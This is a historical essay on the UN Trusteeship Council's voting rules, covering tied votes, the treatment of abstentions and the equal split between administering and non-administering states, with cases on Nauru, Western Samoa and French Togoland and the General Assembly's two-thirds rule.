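In 1952 the Trusteeship Council said it hoped administering states would appoint qualified inhabitants of the trust territories to their own delegations. In resolution 853 (IX) of 1954, the General Assembly made further recommendations on the inhabitants' participation. The United Nations study of Article 86 reports that the Council took note of the resolution but adopted no specific procedures to carry it out. The Council continued to hear selected petitioners, and its visiting missions continued to report local opinion.

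Administering states included more inhabitants of the trust territories in their delegations in the late 1950s. Italy brought Somalia's minister of economic affairs, a member of the territory's legislative assembly and another Somali. France included the finance minister of Togoland and, at two later sessions, a representative from the French Cameroons. New Zealand's delegation at one session had three Samoans: the minister of agriculture and two holders of the high office of Fautua. In 1959 the American delegation included a representative from the Pacific Islands.

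Some of these people held senior posts at home and presumably knew more about their territories than most of the delegates questioning them. But the governing state decided whether to include them in its delegation, which had one vote however many inhabitants it contained. An inhabitant who wanted to criticize the administration would have been freer to do so as a petitioner, though petitioners had to ask the Council for a hearing. The Council heard seven petitioners in person in the spring and summer of 1960.

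In 1959 the Nauru Local Government Council told a visiting mission that it wanted one of its representatives attached to the Australian delegation whenever the Trusteeship Council discussed a mission's report on the island. The Nauruan council did not ask for a vote or a delegation of its own.

The mission thought both sides might benefit from having a Nauruan there as an adviser. Australia accepted in principle that a Nauruan could join its delegation "in some way", but promised only to consider the mission's views when the Council took up a later mission's report. Since missions visited each territory only about every third year, the Nauruans could expect to wait until about 1962 for details.

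## How an evenly divided Council voted

With equal numbers on each side, the Trusteeship Council was bound to have tied votes. Article 89 of the Charter gave each member one vote and provided that the Council would decide "by a majority of the members present and voting", but it did not mention ties. The Council decided for itself how to handle them at its first session, in the spring of 1947.

### The rule on ties

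The Council approved its rules on 23 April 1947. Rule 38 of the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure for the Trusteeship Council* (1947) required the Council to vote again after a tie, either at its next meeting or, if it so decided, after a brief recess. The proposal failed unless the second vote produced a majority in favor.

Article 89 of the UN Charter alone would have defeated a tied proposal, since seven votes out of fourteen are not a majority. Rule 38 added a second vote, which gave delegates time to talk before the result became final. The second vote seldom changed the result. Over four sessions in the mid-1950s, it broke only three of 52 ties, according to the United Nations' *Article 89*, a study in the Repertory of Practice.

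Elections had a different rule because the Council had to fill a post, whereas it could leave a proposal unadopted. If a final ballot between two candidates was tied, the president drew lots.

The president had no casting vote. Each June the Council elected a president by secret ballot from among its members' representatives, and the president had only their own country's vote. Under Rule 22, the president could appoint an alternate or adviser to speak and vote instead, but the president then could not vote.

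A president might also come from a country whose own territory was under discussion. The UN Secretariat's *Suggested Revision of Provisional Rules of Procedure*, a draft dated 18 March 1947, proposed letting such a president hand the chair to the vice-president. It did not require the president's country to give up its vote.

### The argument over abstentions

A majority of those "present and voting" depends on who counts as voting. The Council discussed this question on 8 April, working from the rules of the Preparatory Commission, in which the 51 founding states had planned the UN, and the Secretariat's suggested changes. One change would add a sentence saying that members who abstained or cast invalid votes did not count as voting. The Secretariat reasoned that a member who abstains means to leave the decision to others. Including abstentions in the total would give them the effect of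 votes against.

Padilla Nervo of Mexico was worried about how few votes could carry a decision if abstentions did not count, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh Meeting* (1947), a verbatim record. Nine members were present that day. If three abstained, four votes would be enough, instead of the five needed if abstentions counted. He thought this especially important in a Council that was supposed to have equal numbers of administering and non-administering states. The numbers were unequal at that moment because the Soviet Union was absent, and the administering states had five of the nine votes.

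He then took the problem to what he called the point of absurdity. If seven members of a full Council of ten abstained, two of the other three could decide for everyone.

Padilla Nervo proposed that important decisions should need six votes, a majority of the Council's full membership. He also suggested requiring two-thirds of the members for certain decisions, or settling the quorum, the number of members who must attend for a meeting to be valid. A quorum would not have prevented his extreme case, in which seven of the ten members abstained, because abstaining members still count as present. The Secretariat's draft already had a quorum of two-thirds, which that meeting would have met.

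Pierre Ryckmans of Belgium answered that the Council had no power to require a larger majority, because Article 89 applied to all its decisions "without exception". He also used the article to argue against counting abstentions, citing the Napoleonic Code's rule that readers should interpret a text so that its words have some meaning. If every member present counted as voting, he argued, the Charter's drafters could simply have written "a majority of the members present".

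Ryckmans had the stronger argument about the text. The words "present and voting" are hard to reconcile with a threshold based on the whole membership, and Padilla Nervo did not explain how the Council could avoid applying them. But Ryckmans's reading left the practical problem unsolved, because it meant that the Charter allowed two or three members to decide for the Council whenever the others abstained.

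Sir Carl Berendsen of New Zealand thought it "preposterous" to count a member who deliberately abstained as having voted. He recalled that the chairman of a General Assembly committee had declared a proposal lost because eleven members abstained, although about twenty supported it and ten opposed it. The committee argued for three days and then overruled him by 44 votes to 4.

Ryckmans asked what would happen to a delegate who never raised a hand, even when the president called for abstentions. If announced abstentions counted as votes, he said, there would be four ways to take a position: for, against, abstaining, and disappearing under the table.

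The administering states disagreed among themselves. Belgium, New Zealand and the United Kingdom supported the Secretariat's sentence. Australia and France opposed it because they wanted the Council to follow the General Assembly's practice, which was still unsettled. Liu Chieh of China agreed with the Secretariat about abstentions but not about invalid votes. He argued that a member whose ballot was invalid for a technical reason had still meant to vote and, in so small a body, should have a chance to correct the mistake.

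Francis Sayre, the American president, therefore divided the sentence in two and called for a show of hands on each part. These votes were only meant to guide the drafting committee. Five members favored leaving out abstentions and three opposed it. One member had evidently not voted, but Sayre decided not to ask for abstentions. The proposal would have failed under Padilla Nervo's six-vote threshold.

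The vote on the words about invalid ballots was tied, four to four. Sayre, the Council's president, concluded that the drafting committee would presumably leave those words out. The Council had not yet adopted a rule on ties, but he already assumed that a tie meant no change.

### The final wording

The drafting committee, chaired by Liu Chieh, followed both results. Rule 37 provided that members who abstained "shall not in those instances be counted as voting" and did not mention invalid ballots.

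The rule on ties caused much less trouble. The Preparatory Commission's version called for a second vote at the next meeting and treated the proposal as lost if it still had no majority. On 8 April Benjamin Gerig of the United States suggested excluding elections, which had their own rule, and allowing the second vote after a short recess. Without the recess, a proposal tied on the last day of a session might have to wait about six months for the next meeting.

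Nobody objected to either change. Liu Chieh asked only whether the rule should refer to "matters" or "proposals". No delegate who spoke on the rule suggested a casting vote or any other way to break a second tie.

The drafting committee approved the complete rules unanimously. When the Council reviewed them on 23 April, its only change to rule 38 was to insert a missing "Trusteeship" before "Council", according to the United Nations' *Twenty-Second Meeting* (1947). The British delegate, Thomas, said the Council now had the best rules of any UN organ and proposed little more than moving some commas.

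The Council could amend its rules by a simple majority. In a full Council, though, neither side could win a majority if the other was united against it, so neither could remove the rule on ties by itself. The United Nations study of Article 89 notes that the Council had not changed its voting rules by the mid-1950s.

### The arithmetic of fourteen members

From 1956 to 1959 the Council had fourteen members, seven administering and seven non-administering. If all the members on one side supported a motion and all those on the other opposed it, the vote was 7–7, and the motion failed if a second vote was also tied. Either side could therefore block the other's motions.

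Opponents need all seven of their votes to block a motion that the other seven members support. If one opponent abstains or misses the meeting, the motion passes 7–6. If one opponent changes sides, it passes 8–6. The sponsors also need all their members to vote, because if one member of each side abstains, the vote is 6–6 and the motion fails.

A short formula covers every combination. On the sponsors' side, let *a* be the number of members who abstain or stay away and *c* the number who vote against the motion. On the other side, let *b* be the number who abstain or stay away and *d* the number who vote for it. Then:

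- Votes for = 7 − *a* − *c* + *d*
- Votes against = 7 − *b* − *d* + *c*
- Margin = (*b* − *a*) + 2(*d* − *c*)

The motion passes if the margin is greater than zero. A member who changes sides changes the margin by two, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. If two opponents abstain but one of the sponsors' own group votes against the motion, the margin is 2 − 2 = 0, and the motion fails on a 6–6 tie. The seven seats on each side cancel out, so the formula also works for the ten-member and twelve-member Councils.

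If enough members were present for a quorum, a motion could in principle pass by one vote to none, with the other members abstaining. Padilla Nervo was right about the rule in that sense, although a group that felt strongly about a motion could prevent such a result by voting.

Because the two groups held equal seats, an abstention was a valuable concession. A government that did not want to endorse criticism of another administering state could abstain and let the criticism pass. Its abstention was not always private, because any delegate could request a roll call before the vote, and the record then listed how each member had voted.

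At the Council's eighteenth session, in 1956, one abstention decided a vote. The Council had failed to adopt any of three alternative conclusions about self-government or independence for one territory, partly because of tied votes. The sponsor of one text wanted the Council to include all three in its report to the General Assembly. Other delegations were willing to report the lack of agreement but objected to printing proposals the Council had not adopted. The Council voted 7 to 6, with one abstention, to include all three, according to the United Nations study.

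If the Council had decided in 1947 to count abstentions as votes, that motion would have needed eight votes and failed. The study does not list the votes by country, so it is unclear whether the administering and non-administering states voted on opposite sides. Members did sometimes vote with the other group, as in the votes on Chinese credentials in the same years.

### The same motion under other rules

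The table shows how a motion would fare under the Council's actual rule for ties and under three alternatives. In the column for a fifteenth member, that member's vote is added to those listed on the left.

| Votes of the fourteen members | Council's rule | Casting vote for the president | Neutral fifteenth member | Majority of all fourteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–7 | Fails after a second vote | President decides | Fifteenth member decides | Fails |
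| 6–6, two abstentions | Fails after a second vote | President decides | Fifteenth member decides | Fails |
| 7–6, one abstention | Passes | Passes | Passes unless the fifteenth member opposes it | Fails |
| 8–6 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A casting vote would have ended every deadlock, but the president was a government's delegate. If each group had voted as a bloc, the president's side would have won every contested motion until the next election. The vote for president might itself have tied and been decided by lot, which could have given one side control of the Council for a year by chance. A casting vote would also have been hard to reconcile with Article 89, since it would in effect have given one member two votes.

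A neutral member could have broken tied votes, but Article 86 of the United Nations Charter left no place for one, since any fifteenth state would have been either administering or non-administering. Adding a neutral seat would have required amending the Charter, and both groups would have had to trust whoever filled it, because that member would have decided every motion on which they were solidly opposed.

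The third alternative is Padilla Nervo's six-vote proposal adapted to a Council of fourteen, where a majority of the membership is eight. It would not have broken any ties, and it would have made motions easier to block, because abstaining would have had the same effect as voting against. His other suggestion, two-thirds of the members, would have required ten votes, so a united group of seven would have needed three more from the other side.

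In April 1947 the higher threshold would have protected the critics of the administering states. The administering states had five votes against four, enough to win a contested vote by themselves but not to reach six. Once the Council had equal numbers, they lost that advantage, and the higher threshold would have stopped mainly motions that passed because someone abstained, including criticism that an administering member was willing to let through. Padilla Nervo was responding to a real imbalance, but over the following decade his remedy might well have helped the administering states more than their critics.

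### Whom the default favored

When a proposal failed, the administering state could carry on as before, because it did not need the Council's approval to govern. If the Council tied on a recommendation that Belgium speed up elections in Ruanda-Urundi, for example, Belgium could keep to its existing timetable, and the recommendation's supporters would lose the chance to press Belgium in the Council's name.

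A tie therefore usually hurt the critics more. It also hurt inhabitants who wanted the Council to act on their behalf. Some requests for oral hearings failed on ties, so those petitioners could not speak before the Council.

At its sixteenth session, in 1955, the Council considered two alternative replies to one petition and tied twice on each, which left it with no proposal to act on. It sent the petition back to its Standing Committee on Petitions and adopted a resolution answering it at the following session. The delay did not reduce the administering state's legal powers.

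The same rule could defeat the administering states when they wanted the Council to act. They needed a majority to win its approval for a reform or its support for a plan for a territory's future. According to the United Nations study, a French draft resolution on the future of French Togoland failed on tied votes in this period. France could still govern the territory, but it could not present its draft as the Council's position.

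The effect of a tie also depended on what the Council was voting on. Under the United Nations draft rules, members voted on amendments first and then on the text as amended. If the administering states proposed deleting a sentence of criticism and the vote was tied, the sentence stayed in the draft. But the draft still needed a majority, and if a delegate obtained a separate vote on the sentence, a tie would remove it.

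Because the Council could vote on parts of a resolution separately, a tie on one part did not have to defeat the whole. According to the United Nations study, most of the proposals that failed on ties were parts of texts that the Council otherwise adopted, or alternatives to them. The Council usually still took a position, but left out the passages on which it had split evenly.

Sponsors who wanted to keep such a passage had a reason to tone it down until at least one opponent would abstain. This may be how equal numbers encouraged the moderation that Sydney Bailey saw in the Council. But the pressure to compromise was greater on critics who wanted to change how a territory was governed, because they had to win a vote or an abstention from the other side. An administering state that was satisfied with the status quo only had to keep its own side together.

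## What the tied votes blocked and what passed

Forty-nine proposals failed in the Trusteeship Council in 1955 and 1956 because the vote on each tied twice in a row. According to the United Nations study of Article 89, fifteen failed at the fifteenth session, seventeen at the sixteenth, seven at the seventeenth and ten at the eighteenth. A second vote broke the tie on three other proposals, all on replies to petitions. Two were adopted and one was rejected.

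### What the proposals were about

The study sorts the 49 by subject but gives no figure for the largest group. Subtracting the others leaves about thirty.

| Subject | Proposals lost |
|---|---|
| Parts of replies to petitions, and recommendations on conditions in the territories | about 30 |
| Use of the established petitions procedure for particular documents | 8 |
| Action that the General Assembly had asked the Council to take | 7 |
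| Requests for oral hearings | 3 |
| The French draft on Togoland | 1 |

Most ties affected only parts of adopted texts, or alternatives to them, which is the best general evidence that ties did not paralyze the Council. But a rejected sentence and a refused hearing each count as one tie, and the part that failed could have been the one that mattered most to its sponsors. The eight ties on procedure and the three on hearings, together more than a fifth of the total, concerned how the Council would deal with people who had written to it or wanted to speak.

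In the summer of 1955, the Council tied on both draft replies to a petition and sent it back to the Standing Committee on Petitions. The petition went unanswered for more than six months, until the Council adopted a single draft from the committee early in 1956. The study does not describe the petition or compare the drafts, so the committee may have found a real compromise or may have left out the disputed point.

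The number of ties fell from 32 in the two sessions of 1955, when the Council had twelve members, to 17 in the two sessions of 1956, when it had fourteen. This does not necessarily mean that the two sides agreed more. The study counts ties for only these two years and does not give the total number of votes in any session, so the share of votes that tied is unknown. The eighteenth session had 45 plenary meetings, according to the United Nations' *Index to Proceedings of the Trusteeship Council* (1956). A double tie therefore defeated a proposal about once every four or five meetings that session, and at some meetings the Council voted more than a dozen times.

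### A morning on Western Samoa

On the morning of 9 August 1956, the Council voted on draft recommendations for Western Samoa one paragraph at a time. Of the first eighteen paragraphs, fifteen passed unanimously, two passed on divided votes, and one failed after two tied votes, according to the UN Trusteeship Council's *741st Meeting* (1956). Agreement was probably less common on territories whose future was in greater dispute.

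The paragraph that failed concerned the equipment of health centers and clinics. A Guatemalan member of a visiting mission had told the Council during its general debate that he had noticed shortages in some of them. Sir Leslie Munro of New Zealand objected that a formal recommendation should not rest on one member's remarks, and doubted that the Guatemalan had the medical knowledge to judge. The Council tied 7–7, and tied again after a short recess. Munro still promised that New Zealand would take full account of the Guatemalan's observations.

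The next paragraph asked for, among other things, legislation to support old people, orphans and invalids. Munro said Western Samoa needed no such scheme because the *matai* system, in which the heads of extended families look after their members, already protected these people. He asked for a separate vote on the phrase but said he would abstain. The phrase passed by 6 votes to 5, with 3 abstentions. If New Zealand, the governing state, had voted against it, the result would have been a 6–6 tie, which could have blocked the phrase.

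### Dates for independence

Several ties arose because the General Assembly wanted the administering states to estimate when their territories would be ready for self-government or independence. The United Nations study *Article 76*, on the Charter article that sets out the goals of trusteeship, describes how the Council handled this at its seventeenth session in early 1956.

One draft resolution would have invited the administering states to report on the subject in time for the next Assembly. Its supporters said every territory should have a date for independence, which would help the Council and give the inhabitants hope. Opponents answered that nobody could estimate such a date objectively, and that the trusteeship agreements gave doubtful grounds for demanding one. They also thought a special report would reduce schools, health and the economy to an oversimplified statement about politics.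 The draft failed after two votes tied 7–7.

A second draft passed by 10 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. It asked the UN Secretariat to collect the facts on each territory's progress and told the Council's drafting committees to write conclusions, but it made no new request of the administering states.

The tie had blocked a general demand for independence dates, but those committees revived part of it in a milder form. For several territories, the Council recommended that the administering state set successive "intermediate targets and dates" for political, economic, social and educational progress, and invited it to respond in its next annual report.

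### Three texts on Nauru

On Nauru, the Council could not agree on even a milder request. The drafting committee of Belgium, France, Guatemala and Syria met twenty times without settling what to say about self-government, so on 8 August 1956 the Council had three competing texts, from Guatemala, Syria and Italy.

Nauru had only about 2,000 indigenous inhabitants, and phosphate mining paid for most of its public services. The 1956 visiting mission had suggested resettling the Nauruans in Australia. According to the UN Trusteeship Council's *740th Meeting* (1956), the Australian delegate, Cutts, said it was absurd to set a date for self-government when most of the people were going to move at an unknown time to a country nobody had chosen yet. He also denied that Australia had any formal duty to tell the Council its plans, but said it would keep doing so where it could.

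The Guatemalan text drew attention to the lack of a time limit and called for intermediate dates. Cutts called its account of the facts untrue and biased. Guatemala's delegate, Emilio Arenales Catalán, replied that he had taken the facts almost word for word from Australia's own report and, in places, from a Secretariat paper. Cutts found the Syrian text more moderate but still unacceptable. He was willing to vote for the Italian text, which described the difficulties peculiar to the island and expressed the hope that Australia would keep the goals of trusteeship in mind.

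| Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemalan text | 7 | 7 | 0 | Failed after a second 7–7 vote |
| Syrian text, paragraphs 2 and 3 | 5 | 6 | 1 | Rejected |
| Syrian text, paragraphs 1, 4 and 5 | 7 | 7 | 0 | Failed after a second 7–7 vote |
| Italian text, paragraphs 1 to 5 | 7 | 6 | 1 | Adopted |
| Italian text, paragraphs 6 and 7 | 6 | 7 | 1 | Rejected |
| Italian text without paragraphs 6 and 7 | 5 | 8 | 1 | Rejected |

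The Guatemalan text and the main part of the Syrian one failed on tied votes. A majority voted against the Italian text after the Council had removed its last two paragraphs.

Right after the second tie on the Guatemalan text, before the Council voted on the other two, the American delegate, Sears, explained that he had meant to abstain. He had voted against the text because his abstention would have let it pass, and he had promised to support the Italian one. The Italian text then failed as well. The next day Sears said his delegation had been ready to support all three texts, and that the Council was now in "a ridiculous position".

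Some of the language Cutts rejected was ordinary for the Council. For example, he objected to asking Australia for a "more precise statement" of how Nauru would reach self-government. The United Nations study shows that the Council commended the same idea that year, in nearly the same words, to the states governing several other territories. Arenales Catalán said he had used a familiar formula so that nobody would object. Nauru's size and uncertain future gave Australia a reason to treat the island differently, but the tie also spared Australia a request that other administering states had received.

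Arenales Catalán then proposed that the Council print all three failed texts in its report to the General Assembly. Cutts thought this would set a precedent for reporting the Council's failures instead of its actions. Max Dorsinville of Haiti wanted the texts printed so that the Assembly could see which delegations were not to blame for the lack of progress on its resolutions.

At the next meeting, the Council voted 7 to 6, with one abstention, to print them. Australia, France and Italy had earlier opposed the idea, Guatemala, India, Haiti and Syria had supported it, and Sears had said he would abstain. The totals fit a vote in which all seven non-administering members were in favor, the United States abstained and the other administering states were against, though the records of the debate do not prove it. Each side could still stop the other from speaking for the Council, but the Assembly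 would be able to read what both had wanted to say.

### A referendum without UN observers

In the same weeks, critics of colonial rule also used a tied vote to block a French request for UN observers at a referendum in French Togoland.

A French law of June 1956 authorized a new statute that would give the territory its own government and legislature. The territory would continue to send representatives to the French parliament. The inhabitants would vote to choose between this statute and continued trusteeship. France planned the vote for October and asked the Council to send a mission to observe it.

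Several delegations pointed out that the ballot did not offer independence. They had not seen the statute or the law, and they argued that the General Assembly should arrange the end of a trusteeship together with the governing state, as it had for neighboring British Togoland. Dorsinville thought the statute could only mean that the French Union, the association of France and its overseas territories, would absorb the territory. Supporters answered that observers would give the UN an impartial account of the vote, whatever the UN later decided. France revised its draft to leave open the UN's final position on the terms of the referendum, but the draft was defeated by two 7–7 votes.

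The French delegate announced that the referendum would go ahead without observers and that France refused to share responsibility for delaying Togoland's self-government. The Council then voted 7 to 5, with 2 abstentions, to send the French memorandum to the Assembly. The referendum took place on 28 October 1956. France then asked the Assembly's Fourth Committee to end the trusteeship, according to a United Nations document.

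The critics had kept the Council from lending its authority to a ballot they considered unfair, but they could not stop the ballot. People in French Togoland voted without the outside scrutiny that British Togoland had received five months earlier. In that UN-supervised plebiscite, 93,095 people voted for union with an independent Gold Coast (now Ghana) and 67,492 for separation. At the same session where it deadlocked over French Togoland, the Council recommended steps to end the British trusteeship, with one delegation abstaining and all the others in favor. The two sides could agree on a large question when the governing state accepted UN supervision and the ballot offered a way out of colonial rule.

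### When members crossed over

The published records usually give the totals of a vote without naming the states. The totals can still show that members crossed sides, because each side had seven members from 1956 to 1959. Ten members voted the same way on the second draft on progress towards self-government in early 1956, so at least three must have come from each side. The eight votes against the shortened Italian text on Nauru must have included at least one administering and one non-administering member.

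A 7–7 vote is harder to interpret, because two solid blocs would produce it but so would other combinations. Judging by the speeches, the vote on the Guatemalan text for Nauru probably split between the two sides. Time limits for self-government seem to have united the critics more than most subjects did. At a later session, after another drafting committee had failed to agree on time limits, the Soviet delegate promised to "support fully" the proposals of the non-administering members, according to a UN Trusteeship Council record.

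The administering side depended on votes it could not always count on. The United States had planned to abstain on the Guatemalan text but voted with the administering side, and New Zealand's abstention allowed the phrase on social legislation in its own territory to pass.

The clearest cases of members voting across the divide between administering and non-administering states were the votes on China's credentials at six sessions from 1957 to 1959. At five of these sessions, the Council rejected the Soviet request for a separate vote by 10 to 4, so at least three non-administering members must have opposed it each time.

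The United Nations study of Article 86 does not name the non-administering members on each side, but diplomatic recognition of the government in Beijing suggests how they voted. The Soviet Union, India, Burma and Syria (later the United Arab Republic) recognized it and would account for the four votes in favor. China, Haiti and Guatemala (which Paraguay replaced in 1959) would then be the three that voted with the administering states. This inference is uncertain because recognition was an imperfect guide to votes at the UN. Britain, for example, also recognized Beijing but generally supported American efforts to postpone the question of Chinese representation.

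Opposition was also mild once the Council had settled the procedural point. At all six sessions, it approved the full credentials report with no votes against and between one and four abstentions. At the last of these sessions, in 1959, the Soviet delegate tried to amend the report to delete the Chinese representatives' names. After a long procedural debate, Italy moved that the amendment was inadmissible, and the Council agreed by 10 votes to none.

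These votes concerned the Cold War rather than colonial rule, and a state could side with different partners on each. Haiti, if the inference is right, voted with the Western powers on China, but Dorsinville was among the sharpest critics of France over Togoland and wanted the Assembly to see the failed texts on Nauru. Counting cross-votes on both subjects together would make the Council look less divided over the trust territories than it was.

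### Moderation or dilution

Sydney Bailey, a British Quaker who wrote about the UN, thought that equal numbers were one reason for the trusteeship system's success. He argued this in *The Future Composition of the Trusteeship Council* (1959), as the end of equal membership approached. In a passage quoted in *The Composition of the Trusteeship Council*, he added that the resulting moderation had led the Council, "by and large", to take a technical rather than political approach to its work.

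The French delegate Doise had argued in the debate on printing the Nauru texts that if the Council sent rejected proposals to the Assembly, its members would no longer have a reason to look for a compromise. A delegation that wanted its views in the report could let the vote fail and have its own text printed. Doise had an interest in keeping the Guatemalan text out of the report, but his argument fits Bailey's view that members compromised because they would otherwise achieve nothing.

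There is some evidence that the tied votes encouraged compromise. In 1956, votes on Nauru produced two double ties. When a drafting committee presented the next report on Nauru in 1957, its Guatemalan chairman, Kestler, told the Council that most of the conclusions were "the result of compromise", according to a UN Trusteeship Council record.

India's delegate, Jaipal, viewed the Council's habits much less favorably. On 9 August 1956 he said that some members thought the Council should ask administering states to do only what they were willing to do, while others thought it pointless to ask for what those states were already willing to do. Together, these attitudes left the Council very little to recommend. Jaipal granted that both were probably realistic but said they "inhibited the normal processes of international supervision", according to the UN Trusteeship Council record.

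Harold Jacobson later judged that the Council made more modest demands than the General Assembly, which gives Jaipal some support. But the two bodies also differed in size and in what they knew about the territories, so the comparison does not show how much the equal division of seats moderated the Council's demands.

The same decision can often support either view. On the morning of Jaipal's complaint, Munro announced that New Zealand would vote against a recommendation on Western Samoa's public service. He said that the territory's own representative bodies had agreed to the existing arrangements, and he hoped the Council would not ask for more than the Samoans had accepted. Jaipal himself offered a new version that noted New Zealand's recent law and expressed hope that the powers of Samoan institutions over the public service would grow "in consultation with the Samoan people". Munro accepted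 it, and it passed 11 to 0, with 3 abstentions. Bailey could have cited this as a sensible compromise, but a critic could say that the Council had dropped its request as soon as the governing state objected.

Equal numbers also affected proposals that never reached a vote, which the count of 49 leaves out. In the later debate on time limits, the Soviet delegate had also made proposals about administrative unions in the drafting committee. He said he would not insist on a vote in the Council and wanted another committee to consider them. The drafting committees of 1956 published no records, so much of the bargaining behind the Council's recommendations is hidden. If delegates removed criticism in these committees because they expected a tie, the Council would have looked more united on the issues where equal numbers had restrained it most.

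Bailey's claim about a technical approach holds for much of the Council's routine work, such as its recommendations on farming, teacher training and clinics, but it fits the arguments over Nauru, Togoland and China less well. The Council also made some political criticisms. After riots in the French Cameroons in 1955, France dissolved several political organizations. According to the United Nations study of Article 76, the Council regretted the disorder and the organizations' part in it, but added that dissolving them could not be the final solution. That sentence could win a majority only if at least one administering member voted for it, abstained or was absent.

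Even where the Council was moderate, the equal split of seats may not have been the cause. The Council could only make recommendations, and it relied on the administering states for reports and access. A council with a majority of critics would have had the same reasons to make requests that those states might accept.

Historians could test whether compromise moderated recommendations or diluted them by tracing recommendations from their first drafts to what happened in the territory. If Bailey is right, compromise texts should have led to more change than recommendations that passed by a single vote over the governing state's objections. If the critics are right, the cuts should mostly have removed requests that the governing state could have met, leaving it to do what it had already planned. The final texts alone don't show which view is correct. In one territory, the Council hoped for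 an end to penal sanctions against workers who broke their contracts, and a year later it welcomed the abolition of penal servitude. The Council may have influenced that reform, or the government may have been preparing it already.

Because of the tie, New Zealand received no formal recommendation about equipment for the clinics in Western Samoa, only Munro's promise to take account of what the Guatemalan had seen. New Zealand's next annual reports and the next visiting mission could show whether the missing equipment arrived.

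## How critics of colonial rule worked through the General Assembly

A state that lost a tied vote in the Trusteeship Council could raise the same matter in the General Assembly, where every UN member had a vote and the administering members never numbered more than seven. But this was slow, and the Assembly sent many of the resulting resolutions back to the evenly divided Council for action. The Soviet Union, the loudest critic of the colonial powers, at first refused to sit on the Council.

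### The Soviet Union's empty chair

Article 79 of the Charter required "the states directly concerned" to agree on the terms of each trusteeship, but did not define them. Dallin (1959) recounts in *The Soviet View of the United Nations* that in December 1945, when the United States asked to administer Japan's former islands, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, argued that all the great powers were directly concerned in every agreement. Under that interpretation, Britain would have needed Soviet consent to the terms for Tanganyika.

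The governing states never obtained that consent. In 1946, the Assembly's Fourth Committee approved each of the first eight agreements by 35 votes to 8. The Soviet Union then refused to take part in electing the Council or to attend its meetings, saying that it was "illegally constituted", in the words of the Gisborne Herald's *Russia Ends Boycott* (1948).

Disappointment may have influenced the Soviet Union's attitude to trusteeship as much as the legal argument did. According to Dallin, Moscow took considerable interest in trusteeship in 1944 and 1945 because it hoped for a voice in colonial affairs and for a trust territory of its own, Tripolitania in western Libya. Its attitude cooled after it failed to get Tripolitania, either alone or jointly with Italy. Dallin warns that outsiders had no direct knowledge of how the Kremlin made decisions, so this explanation is an inference from the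 order of events.

The Soviet boycott helped the administering states it was aimed at. The Charter reserved the seat for the Soviet Union, so the Assembly could not elect another critic to fill it. At the first session in 1947, when the Council wrote its rules of procedure, the administering members had five votes and the others four. When the Council grew to twelve members that November, the count became six to five, so the others could not even tie a vote if the administering members voted together.

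In late April 1948 the Soviet Union sent the UN a letter naming Semen Tsarapkin as its representative on the Trusteeship Council, although the agreements had not changed. Dallin attributes the Soviet return to the Palestine question, which was then before the Council and which Tsarapkin had been handling. Under the UN's plan to partition Palestine, the Council was to adopt a statute for an international regime in Jerusalem.

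Administering and non-administering states now had six votes each, but the other five non-administering states did not all side with the Soviet Union. On 29 July Tsarapkin argued that the Council had to adopt the Jerusalem statute even though the rest of the partition plan had failed. The Council voted 8 to 1, with 3 abstentions, to postpone the subject indefinitely, according to The Baltimore Sun's *Soviet Unable to Revive Regime for Jerusalem* (1948). At least two non-administering states must have voted for the postponement.

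The Soviet Union gave up its vote in the Council a second time when it boycotted UN bodies from January to August 1950, this time over China's seat. When it did attend, it accused the administering states of flagrant violations, disguised annexation and deliberately holding the territories back. Dallin describes its recommendations as much the same for every territory. At the Assembly session of 1956–57, the Soviet Union proposed independence for the trust territories within three to five years.

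### From the Council to the Assembly and back

When the Fourth Committee debated the Council's annual report, any delegation could propose a resolution, which needed a simple majority to leave the committee. The draft then went to the plenary, the full meeting of the Assembly, where the same states voted but two-thirds of the members present and voting had to approve it. Article 18 of the Charter sets this threshold for "important questions", which include the operation of the trusteeship system. The United Nations' *Article 18*, a study in the Repertory of Practice, traces how the Assembly has applied the rule. A resolution that passed might address the administering states directly or ask the Council to act, but on the Council the administering members had half the votes.

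Some of them also disputed how far the Assembly could direct the Council. During a Fourth Committee debate on the form of the Council's reports, Cuba proposed an amendment that cited the Charter. According to a United Nations record, one delegate replied that if the committee cited the Charter, it should cite all the relevant articles, above all Article 89 on voting, which he said showed that the Council was a deliberative body. This implied that a body with its own votes could not simply carry out instructions. However, Article 85 placed the Council under the Assembly's authority, and neither article specified how the Council's members should vote.

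The plenary was an obstacle for critics of colonial rule, even though it contained the same governments as the Fourth Committee. In 1947 the committee rewrote five draft resolutions on information from colonies outside the trusteeship system so heavily that they amounted to a moral censure of the colonial powers. Sir Carl Berendsen of New Zealand, who had chaired the group that wrote the original drafts, told the plenary that the originals were reasonable compromises between the two sides, and the plenary restored all five.

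As the UN grew, both the number of votes needed to pass a resolution and the number needed to stop one rose.

| Year | UN members | Votes needed for two-thirds if all voted | Votes enough to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 51 | 34 | 18 |
| 1955 | 76 | 51 | 26 |
| 1960 | 99 | 66 | 34 |

The administering states could not block anything alone at any of these dates. They needed allies in Western Europe, the British Commonwealth and Latin America, or enough abstentions to keep the votes in favor low. The enlargement of December 1955 did not hurt them much, because ten of the sixteen new members were European and only four of those were communist. The seventeen states that joined in 1960 were nearly all newly independent African states. *Decolonizing One Petition at the Time* (Scartozzi, 2017) cites the historian Jan Eckel's count of almost fifty former colonies that joined between 1955 and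 1965, enough to give postcolonial countries a majority.

### Administrative unions

The campaign over administrative unions shows how much critics could lose because of the two-thirds rule. Britain had a scheme for common institutions in Tanganyika, Kenya and Uganda, and Australia planned to govern New Guinea together with its neighboring colony of Papua. When the Fourth Committee discussed these plans in the autumn of 1948, most of the non-administering states that spoke feared that the trust territories would be absorbed into neighboring colonies. Liu Chieh of China, by then the Trusteeship Council's president, wanted the Council to protect each territory's separate political existence.

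The argument was mainly about timing. Critics wanted the administering states to consult the Council before setting up a union. Other delegates thought the Council could only evaluate what an administering state had already done. New Zealand's delegation held that the Charter and the agreements neither required nor forbade consultation beforehand, but that good relations with the Council made it desirable.

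The committee's draft included a paragraph calling for prior consultation. In the plenary, 26 states voted for it and 20 against, with 10 abstentions. That would have met the committee's simple-majority rule, but it was five votes short of the 31 needed for a two-thirds majority under Article 18. Three other passages, which would have committed the Council to a view of the unions before it had investigated them, also failed to win two-thirds. The Assembly then adopted the rest of the draft without objection.

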